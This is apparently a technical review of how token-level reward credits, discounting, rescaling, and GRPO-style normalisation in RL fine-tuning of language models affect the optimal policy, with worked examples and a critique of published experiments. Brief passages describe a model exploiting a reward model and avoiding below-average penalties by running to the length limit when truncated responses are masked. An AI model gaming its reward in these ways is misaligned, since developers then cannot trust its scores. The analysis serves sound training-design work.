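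Even with ω = 0, the learner would maximise a mixture of correctness and process reward. The best policy for that mixture may not be the best one for correctness alone.

### Credits from replayed episodes

The counterfactual credits of Li and colleagues come with the most ambitious claim about own shares. They are meant to separate skill from luck by replaying an episode with some of its actions replaced. For each set of actions to replace, a simulator returns to the first state and proceeds step by step:

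- If the action is in the set, the simulator draws a new one from a baseline policy.
- If it isn't, the simulator repeats the original action as long as the replay is in the original state. Otherwise it draws an action from the current policy.
- If state and action both match the original, the environment responds as it did before. Otherwise the simulator draws a new response.

The value of a set of actions is the original return Y minus the return of a replay with those actions replaced. Shapley values divide the value of the full set among the actions, so the credits add up to Y minus the return with every action replaced.

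The baseline could be a policy that acts at random, a fixed reference policy or the current policy. Li and colleagues use the current policy throughout training, so their baseline changes as the agent learns. Even with a fixed baseline, an action's reward depends on the current policy because it is an average over that policy's episodes.

For example, suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and earns 1 only if it chooses 1 both times. The state records the first choice, and the policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 and is also the baseline. If the agent chose 1 twice, replacing either action alone gives an average return of 0.5, and replacing both gives 0.25. The values are the drops from the actual return of 1, so they are 0.5 for either action alone and 0.75 for both. Replacing the second action adds 0.5 to the value if done before replacing the first and 0.25 if done after, so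 its credit is the average, 0.375.

| Actions | Return | First credit | Second credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 0, then either | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

### What the gradient lemma proves

Lemma 3.5 of Li and colleagues states that, for any baseline policy,

E[ Σₜ φₜ · ∇ log π(xₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ Y · Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | sₜ) ],

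where φₜ is the credit of action xₜ in state sₜ. The left side is an own-share update and the right side is the true gradient.

The equation fails in the two-step task. After a first action of 1, choosing 1 instead of 0 as the second action raises the second credit by 0.75 but the return by 1. The agent reaches this state half the time, so the derivative with respect to the probability of choosing 1 there is 0.375 on the left side of the equation and 0.5 on the right.

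The proof in the appendix replaces the sum of the credits with Y minus the return of the full replay. It then shows that the replay's return contributes nothing on average, because the replay's actions carry no information about the original ones. This argument is correct if the sum of all credits multiplies every action's term. With the sums from the table, the difference is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1, which is the correct value. But in the lemma, each term is multiplied only by its own credit.

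Although the size is wrong, the sign is right, and that is no accident. When the baseline is the current policy, each action's average credit is a positive multiple of its advantage. The paper doesn't give this argument, but it is short. Consider the credit of action x at step t, and compare a replay that keeps x with one that replaces it:

1. If earlier replacements have already led the replay to a different state, the original action x no longer matters. Both replays draw from the current policy at this step, and the average difference between them is zero.
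2. If the replay is still in the original state, one version takes x and the other draws from the current policy. Later actions have the current policy's probabilities in both versions, whether the simulator repeats or redraws them. The average difference is therefore the advantage of x.

So, ignoring discounting, the average credit is k · A(s, x), where k is the Shapley-weighted probability that the replay is in the original state when it reaches step t. k depends only on earlier steps, so it is the same for every action available in that state. In the two-step task, k is 1 at the first step and 0.75 at the second.

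The multiple k can be small late in an episode. It is never below 1/t, because action t comes before every earlier action in 1/t of all orders. If each replaced action has a 50% chance of coming out the same, and a replay that leaves the original path never returns to it, then k is about 0.02 at step 100. Late decisions therefore receive much weaker updates than early ones. With shared parameters, this imbalance could push the overall update in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example with +1.0 and −0.6.

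In practice, the training algorithm, φ-PPO, uses a critic to add later credits to each share. A policy's advantages average zero in every state, so these later credits also average zero, and the average update remains the same multiple of the advantage.

With a fixed baseline, an action's credit can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that starting with 0 earns 0, while starting with 1 earns 1 if the second action is 1 and −5 if it is 0. If the current policy always chooses 1 as its second action, starting with 1 is better by 1 point. But if the baseline acts at random, the first action's credit is −0.25 for 1 and +0.25 for 0. This happens because half the Shapley weight falls on replays that also replace the second action, and a random second action after 1 earns −2 on average. An own-share update would therefore teach the agent to start with 0, even though the two actions' credits sum to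 2 when it starts with 1 and to 1 when it starts with 0.

### The optimality theorem and the moving baseline

Theorem 3.7 states that the policies with the highest expected sum of credits are the ones with the highest expected return. Since the credits add up to Y minus the return of the full replay, their expected sum is

J(π) − J(baseline).

For a fixed baseline, J(baseline) is a constant, so the theorem follows from equal totals. When the baseline is the current policy, the expected sum is J(π) − J(π) = 0 for every policy. For the 50–50 policy in the table, it is ¼ × 0.75 + ¾ × (−0.25) = 0. An agent that always chooses 0 also has an expected sum of zero, so by this measure it is as good as one that always chooses 1. The theorem is therefore false for the baseline that Li and colleagues use in training.

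They argue in their proof that the expected return of the full replay has zero gradient because the replay's actions are independent of the original ones. The actions are independent, but the baseline changes with the policy, so the expected return of the replay is J(π), and its gradient cancels the gradient of the original return. Elsewhere in the appendix, they calculate that the expected sum is zero for the optimal policy, and the same calculation works for any policy.

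The theorem still fails when the rewards are frozen. Suppose the two-step task gives a reward of 0.9 for starting with 0, while choosing 1 twice is still best, with a return of 1. For the 50–50 policy, the average credits are +0.2 for starting with 0, −0.2 for starting with 1, and +0.375 for choosing 1 again. A learner that treated these credits as fixed rewards would get 0.2 for starting with 0 and 0.175 for choosing 1 twice, so it would choose the worse option. With the plain advantages, the totals would be 0.2 and 0.3, which differ by 0.1, as the true returns do.

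φ-PPO avoids both problems by holding the credits fixed for a limited round of updates and then calculating new ones. Ordinary advantages have to be used in the same way, as their expected sum is also zero for every policy. So the case for φ-PPO rests on its credits being positive multiples of the advantage, and Theorem 3.7 adds nothing to it.

### Separate learners for parts of a reward

A reward can also consist of components, such as one score for helpfulness and another for brevity. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studied agents with a separate learner for each component. Each learner estimates the value of every action for its own component, and a central arbitrator picks the action whose estimates have the highest sum.

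Whether separate training works depends on which later actions the learners' value estimates assume. Russell and Zimdars show that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each learner uses Sarsa, which bases its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes. With Q-learning, the result can be suboptimal because each learner's estimates assume that later actions will be the best ones for its own share of the reward, and the agent may not take those actions.

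Suppose that "take" gives each of two components a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. "Wait" leads to a second choice, where the agent can give a reward of 1 to either component but not to both.

| Action | First learner's value | Second learner's value | Sum | Actual best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wait, with Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each Q-learner calculates the value of waiting as if the later choice will favour its own component, so the arbitrator waits and gets 1 instead of 1.2. With Sarsa, if the agent favours the first component with probability m after waiting, the two components' values for waiting are m and 1 − m. These add up to 1, which is less than 1.2, so the arbitrator takes the 1.2 instead of waiting.

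The components add up to the full reward in every possible episode. The error comes from taking a maximum for each component separately, because the sum of the maxima can exceed the maximum of the sum. Adding policy gradients for different components is safe if each uses its component's full return under the one policy the agent follows. Combining the components before learning starts is simpler still. Nath and colleagues do this when they train a model to summarise customers' preferences, weighting a reward model's score at 90% and a check of the output format at 10%.

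### Several agents with one score

The equal-totals theorem also holds for teams whose members maximise the same return. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) proves this for agents that each see only part of their environment and receive one common score at the end of the episode. The proof is the same as for a single learner, but with a joint policy (one policy for each agent) in place of a single policy.

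AREL trains an attention network to divide the final score over time. The network predicts one reward per step from all the agents' observations, and every agent learns from that same reward. It cannot use observations from later steps, so the predicted rewards don't depend on the future and reward-to-go is safe to use.

The theorem applies exactly only if the predicted rewards add up to the final score. AREL uses regression to train its network to match that score, but the training objective also penalises variation between steps, so the network may produce smoother rewards with some error in their total. In their StarCraft experiments, Xiao and colleagues multiply the predicted rewards by 0.8 and add 0.2 of the true score at the end. If the predicted total is never off by more than δ, this weighting lowers the earlier bound on the loss from 2δ to 1.6δ.

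AREL never splits the reward between agents. If it did, and each agent maximised only its own share, the theorem would no longer apply, because it compares joint policies by the team's return. The following scores are invented:

| Agent A | Agent B | Team score | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Help | Work alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Work alone | Help | 4 | 4 | 0 |
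| Work alone | Work alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The shares always add up to the team score, but each agent's share is 1 higher if it works alone, whatever the other does. Both therefore work alone, and the team scores 2 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which dividing the score exactly doesn't prevent.

Difference rewards, which Xiao and colleagues mention among earlier approaches, avoid this conflict. In a simple version, each agent receives the team score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had taken a default action and the others had acted the same way. If the default is "work alone", helping earns an agent 2 whatever the other agent does, and working alone earns 0, so both agents help. The subtracted score doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Subtracting a baseline from a token's return is harmless for the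 same reason. When both agents help, their rewards add up to 4, although the team scores 6.

Difference rewards still don't guarantee the best joint policy. Xiao and colleagues describe a task in which two agents must press two buttons at the same time to open a door. If neither is pressing, one agent can't open the door alone, so its difference reward is zero whether or not it presses, and the door can stay shut.

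## Discounting, rescaling and normalisation

Even if credits add up exactly, the training code may discount them, rescale them, subtract an average or limit extreme values before it updates the policy. Adding the same amount to the total of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does multiplying all totals by one positive number if the objective has no KL penalty. Most other changes to the totals can move the optimum, even if the developer only meant to make training steadier.

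### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward at step t counts for γ^(t−1) times its size, so it matters when each credit arrives. Take two invented responses of two tokens each, with γ = 0.8:

| Credits | Score | Discounted return if the score comes at the end | Discounted return with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.1, 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The credits add up to the scores, but discounting them reverses the ranking of the responses, because the worse response receives most of its credit before the discount applies. In this example, the reversal happens for any γ below 8/9.

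Multiplying the credit at step t by γ^(T−t), where T is the length of the response, repairs this. The discounted value of that credit is then

γ^(t−1) · γ^(T−t) · cₜ = γ^(T−1) · cₜ,

and the credits together are worth γ^(T−1) · R, exactly as much as the score R at the last step. The first response now earns 0.72 and 0.1, for a return of 0.80, and the second earns 0.08 and 1.0, for a return of 0.88.

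When response length varies, the repair's factor γ^(T−t) depends on the final length, so a credit that was prefix-determined no longer is, and reward-to-go can again lead to the wrong policy. If the credits come from prefix scores, a better repair is to multiply the new prefix score by γ before subtracting the old one. This is the original shaping formula, γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), and it does not depend on later text.

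Both repairs restore the discounted final score, which may not be what the developer wants either. With γ = 0.99, a 50-token response that scores 1.0 is worth 0.61, while a 150-token response that scores 1.5 is worth only 0.34. Setting γ = 1 avoids the whole problem, and Cao and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both do so. (The optimality theorem for SCAR mentions a general γ, but its proof adds up undiscounted rewards and so covers only γ = 1.)

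Not all software uses this default. The general-purpose PPO trainer from PyTorch sets γ to 0.99. At that value, credit for the first token of a 256-token response counts about 13 times as much as the same credit for the last. An older version of Hugging Face's *Trainer*, written for language models, used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Setting λ below 1 doesn't change the objective.

The opposite mistake is to discount twice. The counterfactual credits of Li and colleagues divide up a return that already includes the discount, so they treat the credits themselves as undiscounted. The critic's error in φ-PPO is accordingly

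φₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

with no γ in front of the second term. One of their test tasks is a chain of up to 25 steps in which the agent must choose correctly every time to earn the full reward. With their γ of 0.99, a second discount would cut the credit for the 25th action by 21% and leave the first unchanged.

### Rescaling under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, multiplying every score by a positive number c moves the optimum, and a short derivation shows how far. For one prompt, the objective is

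Σ_y π(y) · [ R(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Define a policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives R(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

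The scores enter this formula only through R/β, so multiplying them by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy then gives the higher-scoring response with probability 0.881. If the scores are 1.8 times as large, as in the proof by Koo and colleagues with w₂ = 0.8, the probability is 0.973. If they are twice as large, as in the basic formula of Chan and colleagues, it is 0.982. In either case, multiplying β by the same factor as the scores would return the probability to 0.881.

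Comparing two methods at the same β is fair only if their totals have the same scale. A method that doubles the totals can reach higher scores because doubling weakens the penalty relative to the reward, even if the method's credits are useless. Dividing scores by a running standard deviation also changes the effective β during training.

### Learned mixing weights

Koo and colleagues combine the original score with one or more attributions and search for the best weights. The softmax makes the credits sum to the response's score R, so with one attribution the response earns w₁ · R through its credits and w₂ · R through the original reward. They require the weights to sum to 1, so the total is R for any choice of weights. The same holds if they add attention or LIME as further components. All the candidate weightings therefore have the same optimal policy, and differences between trials must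 come from noise, learning speed or the bias of reward-to-go.

Koo and colleagues choose the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to pick the next one. They judge each trial by the average reward on validation prompts, which doesn't include the KL penalty. Without the constraint on the sum of the weights, the search could improve its results just by raising all of them. In the example above, a sum of 1.8 would raise the average reward from 0.881 to 0.973 without improving credit assignment.

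If the code added the original share at every token instead of once per response, a response of T tokens would receive a total reward of (w₁ + w₂T) · R despite the constraint. With w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2, a 50-token response that scores 1.0 would receive 10.8, and a 100-token response that scores 0.6 would receive 12.48.

### Subtracting a mean

Whitening a set of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It is often used to keep updates at a steady size, but its effect depends on whether the code whitens rewards or advantages.

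Adding a constant c to every token's reward adds c times the response's length to its total reward. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token response with a total of 1.0 and a 40-token response with a total of 1.2. The mean reward per token is 2.2/50 = 0.044. Subtracting this mean from every token's reward lowers the first total by 0.44 and the second by 1.76. The totals become 0.56 and −0.56, so the shorter response now has the higher total.

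If the scores were −1.0 and −1.2 instead, the mean would be −0.044 and the new totals −0.56 and 0.56. The worse response would again get the higher total, but this time it is the longer one. As with equal credit, whether training favours short or long responses depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

Subtracting the mean from the advantages is safe, apart from a small error that arises because the mean comes from the same batch. The rewards have already been summed at that point, so the same constant is subtracted from every token's advantage regardless of response length, and it averages out as any baseline does. Li and colleagues nevertheless don't subtract the mean and only divide by the standard deviation, so that an action with no effect keeps a value of zero.

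### Clipping

Some implementations clip rewards to a fixed range so that a single extreme value can't dominate an update. Clipping individual credits can change a response's total. With limits of −1 and 1, a response with credits of 2.0 and −0.5 drops from a total of 1.5 to 0.5, while one with credits of 0.8 and 0.6 stays at 1.4, so the ranking of the two responses reverses. In the film review from Cao and colleagues, the word "moving" would lose 3 of its 4 points. Adding the lost amount to the last token's reward restores the total, as with any other residual.

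Clipping the whole score before dividing it is less harmful, because it can't put a worse response ahead of a better one, though it can make them equal. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, an optional setting clips each reward to one interval and then maps that interval linearly onto another. Both intervals run from 0 to 1 by default, which suits a checker that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the reward models of Koo and colleagues, whose average scores are well above 1, a typical response would get 1 regardless of its quality.

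PPO's own clipping limits how much one round of updates can gain from changing a token's probability. It is meant to keep training stable, and it doesn't change the rewards or which response is best.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. Ignoring clipping, a response of T tokens with advantage Â contributes

(Â / T) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix),

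which is REINFORCE with Â/T in place of the return. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out what follows. Among right answers, short ones get a larger push per token, so the policy learns to be brief. Among wrong answers, long ones get a smaller penalty per token, so the policy learns to make its mistakes at length.

If every answer scores 1 or 0, a right answer still always has a higher value than a wrong one. But training can nevertheless lower accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first token commits the model to one of two approaches:

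- The first approach is right 60% of the time and always takes 100 tokens.
- The second is right 50% of the time and takes 100 tokens when it is right and 1,000 when it is wrong.

If half the responses use each approach, the mean score is 0.55, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.45 and a wrong one −0.55 (ignoring the standard deviation, which affects both approaches equally). Dividing by length gives an average of 0.0005 for the first approach and about 0.0020 for the second. Updates therefore keep increasing the second approach's share of responses, and accuracy falls from 55% towards 50%.

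Some PPO implementations shared this problem with GRPO. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's objective doesn't include this step. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where each sequence fills a context of fixed length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

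Their own version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as formulated in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). That total still includes the response's own length, so some bias remains. The table shows the penalty per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, as a share of the penalty per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens. In both cases, the group has eight responses, and the other seven have 100 tokens each.

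| Method | Divisor | Relative penalty per token |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Length of the response | 10% |
| DAPO, one group | Tokens in the group | 47% |
| DAPO, 128 such groups together | Tokens in the batch | 99% |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | 100% |

The size of the pool is therefore worth checking. In Swift's *Loss Types*, the DAPO loss counts tokens across all parallel processes. TRL, a widely used training library, counts them within one batch but not across accumulated batches, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, an unofficial copy of TRL's options, lists DAPO's loss as the default and dividing by each response's length as not recommended. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven more methods that don't use length normalisation.

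It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. This didn't happen with Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

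*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) suggests that responses grow longer partly because of the division by the standard deviation. In its experiments on Countdown, a number puzzle, this division made responses grow faster and the reward stall. Responses grew in the same way in a run that used only negative advantages, but not in one that used only positive advantages. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise reports longer outputs from a model trained on both right and wrong answers than from one trained on right answers alone.

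Other results suggest a smaller effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little influence in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the value of right and wrong answers as training data and found the same performance trends with the unbiased loss. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging, as the theory predicts, but harder questions could produce the same pattern.

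### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group mean before dividing by the group's standard deviation, and the subtraction is harmless. Because the mean includes the response's own score, the result in a group of G responses is (G − 1)/G times the difference between that score and the mean of the others. With eight responses, this shrinks every update by an eighth, which affects only the speed of learning.

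The division is a different matter, because each prompt has its own standard deviation. Liu and colleagues call the result a difficulty bias, since questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly get extra weight. With scores of 1 and 0, we can work out exactly what the learner maximises. If the success rate on a prompt is p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the update follows

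∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p).

GRPO thus maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p. For a single prompt, the two have the same optimum, because the arcsine rises with p. A model with shared parameters may have to trade one prompt against another, and then they can disagree:

| Policy | Success on two prompts | Average success | Average of 2 arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|
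| Even | 80%, 80% | 80% | 2.21 |
| Uneven | 100%, 50% | 75% | 2.36 |

The uneven policy scores higher under the normalised objective, even though it gives fewer right answers. This happens however the score is divided among tokens, so exact credits do not prevent it.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem because it scales every prompt by the same factor. TRL offers this as an option but defaults to the group's standard deviation, according to Mintlify's copy of the documentation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* cites a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, which found that combining the group mean with a batch-wide standard deviation makes training more robust.

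With a KL penalty, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the effective β, depending on where the penalty enters. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, in the manual for the training library verl, describes two options. A developer can subtract the penalty from the reward, and the later division then scales the score and the penalty together. If the developer instead adds the penalty to the loss, the division scales only the score, and the effective β for a prompt is β times the standard deviation. That is half of β at a success rate of 50% and about a tenth of β at 1%.

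### Responses that reach the length limit

Some responses reach the maximum length before the model writes an end marker. The earlier theorems cover these truncated responses if the reward model scores them like any others, but developers often treat them differently.

One option is to penalise responses that lack an end marker. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed amount from their scores, and an example command there sets the amount to 1.0. This penalty deliberately changes the objective. Token credits preserve the new optimum only if their totals include the full penalty.

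Cao and colleagues list a penalty of −1 for over-length responses in their summarisation task, but their formula for the token rewards has no term for it. They distribute the whole score there as Shapley credits, so the original final reward has a weight of zero. If the code applied the penalty only to that final reward, the penalty would have no effect. Adding it separately to the last token's reward would avoid this.

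The other option is to leave unfinished responses out of the loss. The argument is that the reasoning may have been heading towards a right answer when it hit the limit, so it seems wrong to penalise it. This masking is off by default in the training library EasyDeL and in Mintlify's copy of the TRL options, though the latter recommends it for stability.

However, a response excluded from the loss gets the same update as one with an advantage of zero, which amounts to giving it the average score. Suppose the group mean is 0.5. A finished response that scores 0.4 has an advantage of −0.1, so training makes it less likely. An unfinished response that would have scored 0.1 gets no update. A model can therefore avoid the penalty for a below-average response by writing until it reaches the length limit.

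The DAPO settings in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* turn on masking, which keeps unfinished responses out of the loss. DAPO also includes a "soft overlong punishment". This punishment can discourage long responses that finish in time, but it can't directly discourage unfinished ones while masking is on.

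## What the training experiments show

If two rewards have the same optimal policy and training reaches it under both, the trained policies should get the same score, apart from sampling noise. In published experiments the scores often differ by a lot, usually in favour of token credits. Such a gap means that at least one run missed the optimum or that the runs weren't maximising the same thing.

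### Scores with and without token credits

Two of the studies, one by Koo and colleagues and one by Cao and colleagues, used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. They took their scores from the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. Koo and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings of chatbot answers.

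Cao and colleagues added two tasks with shorter texts. In one, GPT-2 continues the opening of an IMDB film review, and a sentiment classifier rewards positive reviews. In the other, a 1-billion-parameter model summarises Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The reward model for that task agreed with human preferences about 74% of the time. The table shows average scores on test prompts.

| Task | Study | Final score only | Score split equally | Shapley or SHAP credits |
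|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Koo and colleagues | 5.94 | – | 5.91 |
| UltraFeedback | Koo and colleagues | 4.35 | – | 4.46 |
| HH-RLHF | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |
| IMDB | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| TL;DR | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |

On HH-RLHF, Shapley credits added 0.38 in one study and nothing in the other. Koo and colleagues also tried LIME, which scored 5.86, and attention, which scored 6.24. Their best score on this dataset was 6.58, from a mixture of SHAP and LIME with tuned weights, compared with 5.40 before reinforcement learning. Luck may account for part of that lead, because 6.58 is the highest of nine variants and Koo and colleagues report one figure per method without error margins. Cao and colleagues average their figures over five random seeds.

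The two studies' baselines on HH-RLHF scored 5.94 and 6.93, a larger difference than token credits made in either study. The policies started from different checkpoints, so with a KL penalty they may have different optima. Still, the rest of the training setup evidently affects the score at least as much as the credits do.

Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite shopping queries. The reward was NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant products appear nearer the top of the search results. On Amazon's ESCI queries, OSPO reached a test NDCG of 0.522, compared with 0.418 for GRPO. On queries based on H&M purchases, OSPO reached 0.436 and GRPO 0.379. They also compared OSPO with PPO on the H&M task, using smaller models. OSPO scored 0.361 and PPO 0.333 with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.422 and 0.403 with 3 billion.

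In mathematics, Wu and colleagues report gains of 4.9% on MathVista, a set of problems with images, and 11.5% on AIME24, a competition exam, along with convergence about four times as fast. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so if the gain is in percentage points, it amounts to three or four of them. The baseline receives a reward only for the final answer, while their own learner also receives a process reward, so the improvement could come from the extra reward and not from dividing it among tokens. Setting ω to 0 in their formula would separate these two effects, because every token would then receive the same process reward.

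### What a gap between scores implies

Let J stand for the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, the quantity that training should maximise under a KL penalty.

If one run ends with a higher J than another, the policy with the lower J isn't optimal, and the other may not be either.

A higher score doesn't guarantee a higher J, because a policy can gain score by moving further from the reference policy, which J penalizes. On IMDB, SCAR scored 2.41 higher than the baseline with β = 0.2, so it has the higher J unless its KL divergence exceeds the baseline's by more than 2.41/0.2, or about 12. On TL;DR, with β = 0.05, the threshold is 55. On HH-RLHF, where responses can be up to 256 tokens long, it is only 1.9, so a modest difference in divergence could cancel the gain.

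Cao and colleagues don't list the final divergences, but for IMDB they plot reward against divergence during training. SCAR's curve lies above the baseline's, so SCAR gets more reward at the same divergence from the reference policy. If that is also true at the baseline's final divergence, the baseline did not reach the optimum.

The variation between seeds supports the same conclusion. On IMDB, the baseline scored 6.86 ± 0.86 and SCAR scored 9.27 ± 0.00. With a KL penalty there is a single optimal policy (as long as the model can represent it), so five runs that had all reached it would have nearly identical scores. At least some of the baseline's runs must have ended at a different policy.

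SCAR's consistency is weaker evidence, because a biased learner can be just as consistent. In the earlier two-token example with SCAR's settings, every run that uses reward-to-go settles on the same wrong policy, whose score averages 0.87 instead of 0.95.

Beating the baseline doesn't rule out bias either. Suppose the best policy scores 10. An unbiased learner reaches 7 after 2,000 updates and 10 after 20,000, while a biased one settles at 9 after 1,000. Anyone who stops both at 2,000 updates will see a flat curve at 9 and a lower one that is still rising. The biased method looks better, and for someone who can run only 2,000 updates it is better, but with more training the unbiased method would overtake it.

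Equal scores are also weak evidence that an attribution preserves the optimal policy, because training that barely changes the model gives similar scores under almost any reward. On UltraFeedback, for example, PPO with only the final reward scored 4.35, compared with 4.34 for the model it started from.

The inference is simpler for OSPO because Nath and colleagues use no KL penalty, so J is just the average reward. GRPO ended with a higher training reward than OSPO, 0.7603 compared with 0.6975. If both figures refer to the same training queries, the OSPO policy was not optimal for the reward it was supposed to maximise.

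OSPO's lead appears on queries outside the training data. GRPO's performance on these queries collapsed between steps 400 and 750, which Nath and colleagues describe as overfitting to the reward. They also tested each model with a search engine it hadn't trained on. OSPO led by 0.394 to 0.301 on ESCI, but the two were almost level on H&M, at 0.190 and 0.184. These results are reasonable grounds for preferring OSPO on a shopping site, but they concern generalisation. The claim about the optimal policy is about the training objective, on which GRPO did better.

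### Equal totals with unequal results

Cao and colleagues used an equal split as a baseline. It doesn't indicate which tokens helped, and it has the same totals as the final score. Yet it raised the score by 0.87 on IMDB and lowered it by 0.76 on HH-RLHF.

Response length may explain the difference. It varied little on IMDB, where reviews had 16 to 24 tokens, and much more on HH-RLHF, so the equal split's length bias and weak incentive for late tokens should be worse on HH-RLHF. But slow learning would also produce a low score. The average response length under each reward would help to decide between these explanations.

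The gap is largest on TL;DR, but the baseline's reward there may have included an over-length penalty that SCAR's reward formula omits, so the two methods may have been optimizing different objectives.

The tuned mixtures of Koo and colleagues also have totals equal to the original score (if the code adds the original share once per response), but their test scores on HH-RLHF ranged from 5.74 to 6.58. The lowest came from combining SHAP, LIME and attention, and it was below the 5.94 of the final reward alone. A perfect search shouldn't do worse than the final reward alone, since it could give all three attributions a weight of zero.

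Koo and colleagues blame the search, which had 25 trials of 80 samples each, and say that more attributions would need more trials. This is plausible because a score after 80 samples is a noisy predictor of the score after full training. It is also unclear how much training the tuned models received. The text describes resuming from the best checkpoint of the search, but the pseudocode ends by training a new policy with the best weights. If the final runs did resume, part of the gain from tuning comes from extra training.

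OSPO's results vary even more. On ESCI, NDCG was 0.782 when the method scored runs of up to eight neighbouring segments, 0.595 when the runs were too wide, and 0.113 when the segments didn't have to be neighbours. These three figures are comparable only with each other, because the best of them is far above the main test result of 0.522. The token advantages have the right average in all three cases, so the right average doesn't prevent the collapse. Nath and colleagues attribute the collapse to credit that spreads over unrelated segments.

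### Value loss, win rates and computing time

Koo and colleagues report that token credits greatly reduced the critic's loss, the squared error of its predictions, and they take this to mean that the critic had a good estimate of long-term returns. However, the loss would fall even with uninformative credits. If the whole score arrives at the end, a critic that can only predict the average score has the same expected squared error at every token. Suppose instead that 80% of the score, the weight on the attributions in their untuned runs, is spread equally over 50 tokens and the other 20% arrives at the end. Less reward then remains to predict at each later token, so the average squared error drops to about 42% of its former value, even though the critic has learned nothing new about the text.

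Win rates have the advantage of not depending on the reward model. Koo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model:

| Reward | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
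| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |

Koo and colleagues conclude from the HH-RLHF results that explanation-based rewards avoid overfitting to the reward model. Training with the final reward alone raised the score, but the judge slightly preferred the starting model. SHAP and LIME had lower scores but higher win rates. On UltraFeedback, however, SHAP had a higher score and a lower win rate.

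The overfitting explanation is also in tension with the claim that both rewards have the same optimal policy. If they do, and that policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, then training on SHAP credits leads to the same exploitation. It could avoid overfitting only by stopping before the optimum or converging to a different policy.

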